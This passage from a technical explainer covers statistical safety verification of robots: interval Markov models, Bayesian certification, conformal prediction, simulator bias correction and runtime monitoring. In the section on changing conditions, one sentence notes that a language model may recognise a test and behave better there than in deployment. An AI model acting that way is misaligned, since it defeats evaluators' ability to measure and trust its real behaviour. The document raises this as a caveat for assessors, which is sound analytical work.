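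5. Calculate the lowest and highest chance of satisfying the property from each cell.

The result of step 4 is an interval Markov model. In a Markov model, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, and here each probability is a range. Step 5 works backwards from the end of the run. For a system with no choice of actions, the lowest chance of success with k steps left is

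L(q, k) = min Σ P(q → q′) · L(q′, k − 1)

where the sum covers every possible next cell q′, and the minimum covers all transition probabilities that stay within their ranges and add up to 1. The highest chance uses the maximum instead.

### A three-state example

Suppose that the robot is in the aisle and that each step can end in three ways:

| State after one step | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
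|---|---|---|
| Far side | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Still in the aisle | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Collision | 0 | 0.04 |

The run ends at the far side or in a collision. The property is that the robot reaches the far side within three steps.

To find the worst case, the engineer first gives every outcome its lowest probability. These add up to 0.8, and the engineer then gives the remaining 0.2 to the worst outcomes first. Collision gets 0.04, its maximum, and staying in the aisle gets the other 0.16. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.7 for the far side, 0.26 for the aisle and 0.04 for collision. In the best case, the far side gets the whole 0.2, so the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

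| Steps left | Lowest chance of success | Highest chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 + 0.26 · 0.7 = 0.882 | 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.7 + 0.26 · 0.882 ≈ 0.929 | 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.99 = 0.999 |

Whatever the true probabilities are, the robot passes if the operator requires a 90% chance of success and fails if the operator requires 99.95%. If the requirement is 99%, the engineer needs more data or smaller cells to determine whether the robot passes.

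Showing that failures are rare requires very narrow probability ranges. In this example, the probability of a collision over unlimited time could be as high as 0.04/0.74, or 5.4%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the engineer would have to cut the upper limit on the probability of a collision in one step from 0.04 to about 0.0007.

Some of the width comes from the cells rather than the data. In an example from Badings where the probabilities are known exactly, merging similar states lowers the guaranteed chance of reaching a goal from 48.5% to 45%.

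### Certified regions from a Gaussian process

Jackson and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems with two state variables. One requirement was at least a 95% probability of reaching a target region without first entering a forbidden one. The resulting map shows which cells certainly meet the requirement, which certainly don't, and which remain undecided.

For a linear system, 100 noisy measurements were enough to certify some cells as good or bad. With 500 and then 2,000 measurements, the certified regions grew towards those obtained from the true equations, although the improvement slowed. Some cells stayed undecided even with the true equations, because a cell can contain both good and bad starting states.

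The true systems in these tests move deterministically, and only the measurements are noisy. With a fixed law of motion and no choice of actions, the system either always succeeds or always fails from a given starting state. The 95% therefore measures confidence in the fitted model, not how often the system fails.

Running times rose steeply with the size of the problem. A system with 200 measurements and 1,601 cells took a little over eight minutes on an eight-core computer. A nonlinear system with 2,000 measurements and 16,384 cells took 91.2 hours. The time per cell rose from about 0.3 to 20 seconds, roughly as expected, since the time for the slowest step grows with the square of the number of measurements.

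The state space explosion is a harder problem. The nonlinear system had 128 cells along each of two dimensions. A system with four dimensions and the same resolution would have 268 million cells, which would take about 170 years at 20 seconds each. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 dimensions, because each joint has a position and a speed.

### Certified regions from a Bayesian neural network

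In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues studied a simulated object that had to reach a goal within 50 steps while avoiding obstacles. The object's state had four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to learn its dynamics with a network of 50 hidden neurons.

Their method also works backwards from the goal, but calculates only a lower bound on the chance of success. For each cell, it samples sets of weights from the posterior and puts a small box around each set. It accepts a box if every network in the box maps every state in the cell to a state whose guaranteed chance of success is high enough. The posterior probability of the accepted boxes then gives the bound for that cell.

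The researchers verified an ordinary learned policy on each of three obstacle layouts. They also computed a new policy by trying 100 actions in each cell and keeping the action with the best guarantee.

| Layout | Policy | Success in simulation | Average guaranteed probability | Share of states with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 78.9% | 21.2% | 63.9% |
| One obstacle | Computed | 94% | 78.9% | 80.8% |
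| Three obstacles | Learned | 80.5% | 19.2% | 48.4% |
| Three obstacles | Computed | 94% | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 81.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Zigzag | Computed | 100% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

Verifying a policy took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and computing a new one took about eight. The computed policies also succeeded more often in simulation, so the guarantee seems to be a useful training target even where it is too loose to serve as a safety case. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports certifying policies in more than ten dimensions. This is feasible only with very coarse cells or in a small part of the space, because dividing each of ten dimensions into ten intervals already produces ten billion cells.

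These guarantees apply to the approximate posterior, not to the real system, and a worse approximation can produce a higher guarantee. On the layout with one obstacle, variational inference raised the learned policy's average guarantee from 21.2% to 39.9%. Wicker and colleagues attribute this increase to variational inference's known tendency to understate uncertainty. Its estimates of model uncertainty were five to ten times smaller than those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. An engineer who picks the inference method with the highest guarantee may therefore be picking the most overconfident one. The calculation itself can also loosen the guarantees. The average guarantee fell from 81.1% to 62.1% as the network went from one hidden layer to three. Sampling more weights raised it to 86.7% but took 1.5 times as long.

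### Errors over many steps

Small uncertainties compound over a long run. In the nonlinear Gaussian-process test, the undecided region was larger for runs of unlimited length than for a single step.

For the Bayesian neural network, the published formula ignores the 1% of noise values furthest from zero in each dimension. In four dimensions, this multiplies the guarantee by 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, at every step, so the guarantee cannot exceed 67% after ten steps or 13% after 50. The published averages seem inconsistent with these limits. On the layout with one obstacle, the guarantee averages 78.9% over all states, but only 80.8% of states have any guarantee, so the average among those is 97.6%. The formula gives at most about 96%, even for a state one step from the goal. The experiments may have handled the noise differently from the formula, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

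A more basic issue is that Wicker and colleagues draw new weights at every step, as is common in this field, even though the real law of motion, while unknown, doesn't change from step to step. Suppose the robot drifts 1 cm per step, always to the same side, but the engineer doesn't know which side. After 50 steps it will be 50 cm off course. If the model draws a new direction at every step, the drifts mostly cancel, and the typical deviation is only about 7 cm.

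Redrawing the network at each step can also overestimate risk. If 1% of the candidate networks lead to a collision whenever they are used, the collision probability is 1% when one network governs the whole run, but 39% when the model draws a new network at each of 50 steps. A guarantee for the redrawn model may therefore not hold for a system with one fixed, unknown law of motion.

### Sampling whole models

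Drawing the unknown parameters once and keeping them for the whole run avoids this problem. Badings uses this approach for Markov models with a distribution over their parameters. The engineer draws N sets of parameters, calculates each resulting model's probability of satisfying the property, and counts the models that fall short of the requirement.

If none of the sampled models falls short, the zero-failure formula applies, with models in place of crossings. If the warehouse engineer draws 2,995 sets of parameters from the posterior and the robot meets its limit in all of them, they can claim with 95% confidence that it does so for at least 99.9% of the posterior. Statisticians call this guarantee "probably approximately correct", "approximately" because a small share of the parameter sets may still fail and "probably" because the sample may be misleading. In the earlier stopping example,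 about 23% of the sampled models would fail, so the engineer would see the problem almost immediately.

Badings tested the method on a simulated drone that has to reach a target while avoiding obstacles in changing weather. The model had 900 parameters and about 10,000 states, and the requirement was a 90% chance of arrival. Analysis of 5,000 sampled weather conditions showed, with 99.99% confidence, that the drone would meet the requirement in at least 90.6% of conditions when all wind directions were equally likely. When northward or westward wind was twice as likely, the figure was about 77%. Each analysis took 9.5 minutes on average. As with ordinary simulated runs, the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the model.

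Badings's formula for tests with some failing models divides the permitted error by N. If the requirement is fixed in advance, this division is unnecessary because an ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit applies. Using that limit in the first weather case would raise the guaranteed share by roughly one percentage point.

The drone's results assume that it observes the weather parameters before it sets out and then follows the best policy for them. A warehouse robot with one fixed controller cannot adapt its policy in this way, so the engineer should test that controller unchanged on every sampled model. The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the samples come from, so if the posterior is too narrow, the sampled models will cover too small a range.

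### When every candidate is wrong

Bayesian methods assign probabilities to a set of candidate models, and Salamati and colleagues explicitly assume that the true system is one of them. Under this assumption, more data bring the posterior closer to the truth, but if the true system is not in the set, more data can narrow the posterior around a wrong model.

Suppose that 2% of the robot's stops are on a wet patch, where it needs 6 cm more to stop. The true collision rate is then about 2.2 in 1,000, more than twice the limit. There is an 83% chance that none of the nine test stops is on the wet patch. Even a long test that includes wet stops will mislead the engineer if the model has a single average stopping distance, because a few long stops barely change the average. Here a plot of the individual stops would reveal the problem sooner than the posterior would.

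The Gaussian-process error bound doesn't assume that the prior is correct, but it needs a limit on the unknown function's norm, which measures how sharply the function varies. Jackson and colleagues derive this limit from the function's largest value and the kernel's smallest value, but their formula does not hold in general. For example, a function that goes from 1 to −1 between two points with a kernel correlation of 0.99 has a norm of at least 14, while the formula, applied to the stretch between those points, gives about 1. The functions in their tests are smooth, so the certified regions may still be right. For a robot whose wheels suddenly lose grip, the bound could be far too tight. A valid limit must come from knowledge of the physics, since a finite set of measurements can't rule out a sudden change between them.

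### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on describing the law of motion and measures how wrong the predictions are on data kept out of training. The predictor can be any model, even a bad one. With 99 held-out cases, a 90% error region takes four steps:

1. Predict the outcome of each case.
2. Record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest as the radius.
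4. Draw a region of that radius around every new prediction.

This works because, if the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. The regions are valid even when the predictor is poor, but they are then large.

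For a robot, the engineer can treat a whole crossing as one case and record its largest prediction error. If the robot sets out only when its predicted path, widened by the radius, is clear of obstacles, it will collide in at most 10% of planned crossings. This method avoids the grid of cells and the compounding of errors from step to step. It still needs a lot of data, since a region that fails in at most 1 in 1,000 crossings requires at least 999 held-out crossings.

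The 90% is also an average over all kinds of crossing. If 5% of crossings involve a forklift, the regions could contain the true path in only 14% of those crossings and 94% of the others, and the average would still be 90%.

### Calibration under a new policy

Exchangeability fails if the robot changes its behaviour. The data for a learned model usually come from an older policy, and a new policy may move faster or visit places that the old one avoided. The physics is the same, but the model now has to make predictions for different states and actions.

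Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much this matters. They used a published world model, a neural network that predicts a numerical summary of a robot's next camera image from the robot's planned movement. Their data were 192 one-step transitions from a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding objects. They calibrated 90% regions on a sample weighted towards small movements and tested them on one weighted towards large movements, for which the model's errors tended to be bigger.

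To correct for the change, they weighted each calibration case by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, as in importance sampling. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, which doesn't require knowing the new cases' outcomes.

| Strength of the change | Coverage of ordinary 90% regions | Coverage after reweighting | Effective number of calibration cases (of 500) |
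|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Weak | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Calibration under one policy did not carry over to another, even though the model and the robot were unchanged. Capping the weights at 5 under the strong policy change raised the effective number of cases to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%.

The experiment is more convincing as evidence that the ordinary regions fail than as evidence that the correction works. Mittal and Gupta created the change by resampling the same 192 transitions, so every "new" case already existed in the old data. They also gave the classifier the same feature they had used to create the change. In practice, a new policy may take the robot to states with no earlier data, where no weight can help, and the engineer may not know which features matter. Their guarantee also covers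 only single steps, whereas a policy can shift which states the robot reaches more and more over a whole run.

An engineer who can run the new policy safely should therefore use it to collect fresh calibration data. If that is too dangerous or expensive, reweighting the existing data is a substitute, but it sharply reduces the effective sample size. Under the strong change, 500 reweighted cases were equivalent to about 73 unweighted ones, fewer than the 99 that an ordinary 99% region requires.

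## Correcting simulator results with real trials

Running a simulator more often makes its estimate more precise but not more accurate. If the simulated floor has slightly too much grip, the simulated crossings are slightly too safe, however many are run. A modest number of real trials can measure and correct this error, but those trials then largely limit how precise the corrected estimate can be.

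### Bias that more runs cannot remove

Suppose, again for illustration, that the warehouse robot collides in 1.5 of every 1,000 real crossings, above its limit of 1, but in only 0.8 of every 1,000 simulated crossings. The table shows what the engineer would typically find.

| Simulated crossings | Collisions | 95% interval, per 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.35 to 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
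| 1 million | 800 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Only the widest of the three intervals contains the true rate. After a million crossings, the engineer has seemingly overwhelming evidence for approving an unsafe robot.

If q is the simulator's collision rate and p the real one, the expected squared error after N simulated crossings is

q(1 − q)/N + (q − p)²

More crossings shrink only the first term. In this example, the bias is already the larger part of the error after about 1,600 crossings.

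### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a few trustworthy measurements to correct a large number of cheap predictions. Astronomers can use it, for example, to combine a few galaxies that people have classified with many that software has. For a robot, the simulator supplies the predictions:

1. Draw many scenes from the operational profile and simulate the robot in each.
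2. Choose some of these scenes at random and repeat them in the real world.
3. In each repeated scene, subtract the simulated result from the real one.
4. Add the average difference to the average of all the simulated results.

Let S(x) be 1 if the robot fails in the simulated version of scene x and 0 otherwise, and let Y(x) be the same for the real version. With N simulated scenes, of which the engineer repeats n, the estimate is

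p̂ = (1/N) · Σ S(xⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ [Y(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ)]

The estimate adds and subtracts the simulator's average failure rate, which leaves the real rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is.

This example uses the robot's other requirement, reaching the far side within 60 seconds, because collisions are too rare to make a clear example. The engineer simulates 20,000 crossings, and the robot is late in 6.5% of them. The engineer then repeats 400 of these crossings in the real aisle.

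| | Late in reality | On time in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Late in simulation | 20 | 4 |
| On time in simulation | 16 | 360 |

The average difference is (16 − 4)/400, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9.5%. The real crossings alone give 36/400, or 9%. The corrected estimate is higher because the 400 scenes happened to be slightly easier than average. The robot was late in 6% of their simulated versions, compared with 6.5% overall.

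The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n

The standard error is 0.17 points for the simulated average and 1.11 points for the correction, which makes 1.12 points in total.

| Evidence | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated crossings | 6.5% | 6.2% to 6.8% |
| 400 real crossings | 9.0% | 6.2% to 11.8% |
| Both combined | 9.5% | 7.3% to 11.7% |

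The correction makes the interval more than six times as wide as the simulator's own, which was narrow only because it left out the bias. The combined interval is still narrower than the one from real crossings alone, and matching it without the simulator would take about 650 real crossings. A billion more simulations would hardly narrow it, because the standard error cannot fall below the correction's 1.11 points.

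### SureSim

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this method to a robot arm and called the result SureSim. They wanted to know how well two policies would handle objects that were not in their training. One was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a movement step by step, which they had trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model they had adapted to put seven kinds of object into a box.

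They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to build a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They reproduced the arm, the cameras, the table and the object's position in the simulator. They gave the policy the same random seed in the real and simulated versions of each scene, because a policy that makes random choices might otherwise succeed in one and fail in the other by luck. Because a real object never sits exactly where the simulator puts it, they simulated 20 starting points within a 2-centimetre square and averaged the scores. An attempt could earn partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

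With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations of the diffusion policy, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an equally narrow interval without simulation. For π0, tested from four starting positions, it saved over 20% of the real trials, but it saved none when the hardest position was dropped.

SureSim computes these intervals with a betting-based method that is valid for any number of trials, instead of the normal approximation used in the warehouse example. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a version that also lets the tester stop at any time.

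### Why the saving is modest

The number of real trials needed depends on how much the real-minus-simulated differences vary. If σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them across paired scenes, then

Var(Y − S) = σ_Y² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Yσ_S

The simulator helps only if this variance is smaller than σ_Y², the variance of the real scores. An engineer can multiply the simulated scores by a constant before using them. The best constant reduces the variance to σ_Y²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real scores, so even unlimited simulation can save at most a fraction ρ² of the real trials. A correlation of 0.7 limits the saving to 49%, and saving 90% requires a correlation of about 0.95.

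| SureSim experiment | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Given these variances, the savings in the first two rows could have reached 48% and 35%. The actual savings were smaller, at least partly because SureSim's intervals have to allow for a wider range of values than the scores' range of 0 to 1.

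In the last row, π0 had an average real score of 0.98. There were almost no real failures to predict, so the occasional simulated failures only added noise. This is discouraging for safety testing, because any robot worth certifying will nearly always succeed.

### Video models as simulators

Building a physics simulator of every scene is slow, so many researchers now use video world models instead. These neural networks generate the next few camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The policy responds to the generated images as if they came from its cameras, and a person or another model labels the resulting video as a success or failure.

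Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied what makes such a model a good evaluator. They chained 324,000 short generated clips into complete attempts at tasks, and people rated how well each attempt matched the real one. Producing realistic images for a few seconds was not enough to make a model a good evaluator, because small errors accumulated until an object changed shape or the camera view drifted. Some common measures of video quality were misleading. For example, a completely still video scores very well for background stability, although it shows nothing the robot does.

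The model built from these findings, also called GigaWorld-1, scored 14.9% higher than a strong general-purpose video model on an average of six measures of the video, such as sharpness and the path of the robot's arm. This average does not measure agreement with real success rates. In a separate comparison of success rates on four tasks, models from a public competition often overestimated how well the policies would do, while GigaWorld-1's estimates were closer to the real rates.

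The judge also makes errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows examples in which a language model gave top or nearly top marks to videos where the scene had hardly changed. A correction based on real trials accounts for the judge's mistakes as well as the video model's, provided that the real outcomes come from a more reliable source than the judge.

### Right order, wrong rates

Most studies of video models report the correlation between predicted and real success rates across several policies. A high correlation helps a developer choose between policies, but it does not show that the predicted rates are accurate. A simulator that halves every collision rate ranks robots correctly and has a correlation of 1, but a robot that collides in 1.5 of 1,000 real crossings would pass with a simulated rate of 0.75 per 1,000.

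Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares a video model's predictions for eight versions of a policy with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. *ViTacWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 over 600 pairs of real and generated attempts, but success rates in the generated attempts were 9 points too low on average and 26 points off in one case.

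Reported correlations also vary widely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test by comparing five policies within each task, including three versions of one model trained on different amounts of data. The best of seven video models had an average correlation of 0.60, and two had negative correlations. Rerunning the reference simulator gave 0.94, so chance explains little of the shortfall.

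### Imagined successes

Video models can err in either direction, but showing success where the robot would fail is the more dangerous error. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) calls this optimism bias and attributes it to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on few examples of dropped cups may show the cup arriving safely even when the gripper opens too early.

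Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the bias by altering successful movements and running them to confirm which failed. On 484 failures in a set of simulated tasks, a model trained on the standard data predicted success 80% of the time. Further training on confirmed failures reduced this to 30–43%. On a real robot arm, the share of failures predicted as successes fell from 90% to 33%, although that comparison used only 30 failures.

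A model can also have a low rate of imagined successes because it predicts failure for almost everything. On another set of tasks, the model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it predicted failure for 99% of successes.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the bias by penalising its video model for impossible events, such as an object rising after the gripper has missed it. The paper compares this model with an earlier one, Ctrl-World, on 240 attempts by four policies.

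| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average bias in the success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Average size of the error | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Rank correlation | 0.85 | 0.94 |

DreamTrue's bias is close to zero because its 12 imagined successes and 11 imagined failures almost cancel. They would not cancel for a much better or worse policy. If the same error rates applied, DreamTrue would estimate a success rate of about 88% for a policy that succeeds 99% of the time, and about 12% for one that succeeds 5% of the time.

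By SureSim's formula, the paired outcomes would reduce the number of real trials needed by up to 64% with DreamTrue and 45% with Ctrl-World. These figures are probably optimistic, because they pool easy and hard tasks and the "true" outcomes came from a physics simulator instead of a real robot. The video models also replayed movements that the policies had already made, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy reacts to the generated images.

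The video models' errors are especially large where a small change in the scene makes a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped sharply. The models underestimated the change in success rate in 95% of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Only two of the seven models predicted a fall, each of 20 points, and four predicted an improvement.

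### What an assessor should check

An assessor who receives a corrected estimate should first ask who chose the real trials, and how. Suppose the warehouse engineer ran the 400 real crossings only in the mornings, when traffic is light and the simulator underestimates the rate of late crossings by one percentage point instead of three. The corrected rate would be 7.5% instead of 9.5%. Some scenes may be more likely to be chosen than others, but the engineer must know each scene's chance of being chosen and weight the results accordingly.

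SureSim met this condition only approximately. Its extra simulations used objects from a separate library, because nobody has thousands of real objects with matching 3D models. In the four-position experiment, π0 averaged 0.82 on simulated copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the library objects. If the library objects are harder, the corrected estimate is about 5 points too low, and the interval does not account for this error.

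The real and simulated versions of each scene should also match as closely as possible. A poor match lowers the correlation and makes the simulations less useful, but it does not bias the estimate as long as both versions follow the operational profile.

The policy must stay the same because the correction measures the simulator's error for that policy only. A faster policy might slide on a floor where the old one never did, just as conformal regions calibrated under one policy failed under another. The simulator must stay the same too. If the engineer tunes it to match the 400 real crossings and then calculates the correction from the same crossings, the correction will be too small, so any tuning needs separate real trials.

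Finally, the assessor should count the real failures. If the robot collides in 1.5 of 1,000 crossings, there is a 55% chance that 400 real crossings include no collision. If their simulated versions include none either, every difference is zero. The formula then gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty, which leaves the simulator's narrow, wrong interval unchanged. With 95% confidence, 400 matching pairs show only that fewer than about 7.5 in 1,000 crossings end in a collision in reality but not in simulation. Adding this to the simulated rate of 0.8 in 1,000 gives an upper limit of about 8 in 1,000 for the true rate.

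For very rare failures, the simulator may not save any real trials. Suppose an extremely large simulation gives a collision rate of 0.2 in 1,000. To show that the real rate is below 1 in 1,000, the engineer must show that collisions missing from the simulation occur in fewer than 0.8 of 1,000 crossings. That takes about 3,740 paired crossings without such a collision, while the ordinary zero-failure test takes 2,995 real crossings and no simulator. The engineer can produce more failures by choosing dangerous scenes more often and weighting them, as in importance sampling. But if the engineer uses the simulator to help identify dangerous scenes, the engineer will seldom test those that wrongly appear safe in simulation.

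## Keeping the guarantee valid when conditions change

A corrected estimate describes the warehouse, its people and the robot's software as they were during the real trials. The operator may later rearrange the racks, the developer may update the controller, and forklift drivers may learn that the robot always gives way and start cutting in front of it. A language model may also recognise a test and behave better there than it does in use.

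### How far a shift can raise the failure rate

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions tested and the conditions met in use. One way to measure it is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If P is the distribution in the test and Q the distribution in use,

d = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

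The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A failure is one of these events, so its probability cannot differ by more than d:

Q(failure) ≤ P(failure) + d

If the tests support a bound of 0.001 and the distance is 0.01, the bound in deployment is 0.011, eleven times the warehouse operator's limit. The failure rate can rise that much if 1% of crossings take place in conditions that the tests never included and the robot collides on every one of those crossings.

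The rise is usually much smaller. The two sites in the earlier forklift example differ only in the share of crossings with a forklift present, 5% at one and 60% at the other, so the distance d is 0.55. The formula's upper bound on the collision rate at the busier site is then above 55%, but the actual rate is about 1 in 780. An engineer who knows the failure rate for each kind of crossing should recombine those rates in the new proportions and use the general bound only for changes that can't be broken down this way.

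Showing that d is small is also hard. To claim with 95% confidence that unfamiliar conditions make up less than 0.1% of crossings at a new site, the engineer must observe 2,995 crossings there without meeting any. A new zero-failure test of the robot would take the same number of crossings, but cameras can make the observations before the robot arrives, when it can't hurt anyone.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the inequality to a different event, an agent halting because its situation looks unfamiliar. The agent's halting rate in a new environment can differ from its rate in training by at most the total variation distance.

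Total variation ignores how similar two conditions are. If every rack stood exactly 1 millimetre further left, the old and new positions would never coincide and d would be 1, although the shift would hardly affect the robot. The Wasserstein distance, which *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses for learned controllers, measures how far the probability has to move, so here it would be 1 millimetre. To get a bound from this distance, we need a limit on how quickly the outcome changes with the conditions. Such a limit is plausible for the robot's clearance in centimetres, but a pass-or-fail result can change within a millimetre.

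### When the model changes its own conditions

The model under test causes some shifts itself. Suppose forklift drivers cut in front of the robot in 1% of crossings during its first month, and it collides in 1 of 200 such crossings and 1 of 5,000 others (illustrative figures). Its collision rate is about 1 in 4,000 crossings. If drivers come to trust its brakes and cut in 20% of the time, the rate rises to about 1 in 860, which exceeds the robot's limit even though its software hasn't changed. No test before deployment could have included this change in behavior, because the drivers had not yet encountered the robot.

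*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes a similar problem in electricity grids. Grid operators check that the network would survive the loss of any one component. They can score each possible loss with a fast approximate model and skip the exact calculation for those that score as safe. Historical data can show how many of the skipped cases are dangerous. But if a learned controller runs the grid closer to its limits, the same score corresponds to a higher risk. Reweighting the old data would require the ratio of new to old probabilities, which is unknown after such a change. The paper instead audits a fresh random sample from the grid as it now runs.

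*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) also uses fresh runs after learned safety filters change how a controller behaves. Its formula for the resulting safety probability gives the same limit as the Clopper-Pearson method, so it offers no statistical shortcut. When the engineer cannot describe the shift, the new conditions need their own test.

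### Updating the estimate during operation

A robot that keeps working also keeps producing data. Verification during operation uses them in a loop:

1. Observe events such as completed tasks, failed attempts and hours without damage.
2. Update the estimated rate of each event.
3. Recompute the probability that the robot will satisfy its property.
4. If the result crosses the required limit, change the plan, slow down or stop.

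Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, built such a loop for an underwater robot that inspects and cleans the chains anchoring floating wind turbines. They model the robot as a continuous-time Markov chain that moves between states such as "inspecting" and "cleaning" at certain average rates. The data never determine a rate exactly, so they give each unknown rate as a range, as in the interval models used for learned dynamics.

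Failed cleaning attempts are common, so the robot can learn their rate from experience. Let λ₀ be the rate expected beforehand and t₀ the length of observation that this expectation is worth. After n events in time t, the estimate is

λ = (t₀ · λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

which is a weighted average of the expected and observed rates. Since experts seldom agree on exact values, the method accepts a range for λ₀ and another for t₀, and reports the lowest and highest results.

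The warehouse robot's emergency stops illustrate this, using hypothetical figures. Suppose the engineer expects 2 to 4 stops per 100 hours and gives this estimate as much weight as 100 to 200 hours of data. If the robot makes 3 stops in the next 100 hours, the range narrows to 2.3–3.7. If it makes 12, the range widens to 5.3–8.0, which is a useful warning that the data contradict the prior. But the new range does not include the observed rate of 12, so if the aisle has changed, the estimate lags behind the change.

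The rate of catastrophic damage needs a different estimator because the robot should never cause any. The only evidence is that the robot has run for time t without damage, which has probability exp(−λt) if the damage rate is λ. Zhao and colleagues ask experts only for statements such as "the rate is below ε with probability θ", and then find the most pessimistic prior consistent with those statements. This extends conservative Bayesian inference to continuous time. The same estimator handles one-off successes, such as cleaning a particular chain.

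Suppose the warehouse engineer is 90% sure that the robot causes serious damage less than once in 10,000 hours. The upper estimate is 5.1 per 10,000 hours after 100 hours without damage and 1.5 after 1,000 hours, and it then levels off at 1.1. It stops there partly because the formula is simplified for fast calculation on board. The exact worst case would keep falling towards 1.0, the rate in the engineer's belief.

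### The underwater mission

The simulated robot had to visit six chains. Before each cleaning attempt, it compared plans for which of the remaining chains to clean. A plan was acceptable if its probability of catastrophic damage was at most 5% and its expected energy use did not exceed the energy left in the battery. Among acceptable plans, the robot chose one that cleaned the most chains.

At the third chain, the robot had eight plans. All were acceptable at first, so it chose to clean every remaining chain. The attempt failed, which used energy and lowered the guaranteed reliability, so that plan was no longer acceptable. Three plans now tied for the most chains cleaned, and the robot picked one at random. After another failure, only five plans were left. The robot chose the best of these and succeeded on the third attempt.

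The study's *Supplementary Material* (2023) describes a case in which the robot kept failing, and the range for its reliability widened with every attempt. The range stayed above the required 95% for three attempts but fell below it on the fourth. No other plan was acceptable either, so the robot skipped the chain.

This is sensible behavior, and the simulation shows that the loop works from end to end. It is weaker evidence that the 95% figure means what it appears to mean. For the damage rate, the prior put about 88% of the belief below roughly 1 or 2 in 100 million per unit of time, another 10% within about ten times that, and the last 1% to 2% above that with no upper limit. By the published formula, that remainder contributes more to the upper estimate than everything else combined until the robot has cleaned safely for about 100,000 units of time, far longer than a six-chain mission.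 The decision to continue or skip therefore depends heavily on the 1% to 2% of belief that nobody had specified.

Zhao and colleagues name computing time as another limitation. Nearly all of it goes into recalculating the properties, and the number of plans doubles with each additional chain left to visit.

Real logs also have gaps. Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, check such logs after the system has run. They simulate random trajectories, keep those that pass through every recorded measurement, and check those for violations. With a uniform prior, they need 1,145 matching trajectories without a violation to reach odds of 100,000 to 1 that at least 99% of matching trajectories are safe. A matching trajectory with a violation shows only what could have happened between two log entries, so they go too far in treating it as a real execution that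 confirms the system is unsafe.

### Starting from what people have observed

Every estimator of this kind needs starting values. Few people can say how likely a robot is to move from one internal state to another, but they are more likely to know how often it finishes the job. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) presents EPIK, a method that uses such knowledge to estimate the transition probabilities. EPIK runs before deployment, and its output can serve as the prior for a loop like the underwater robot's.

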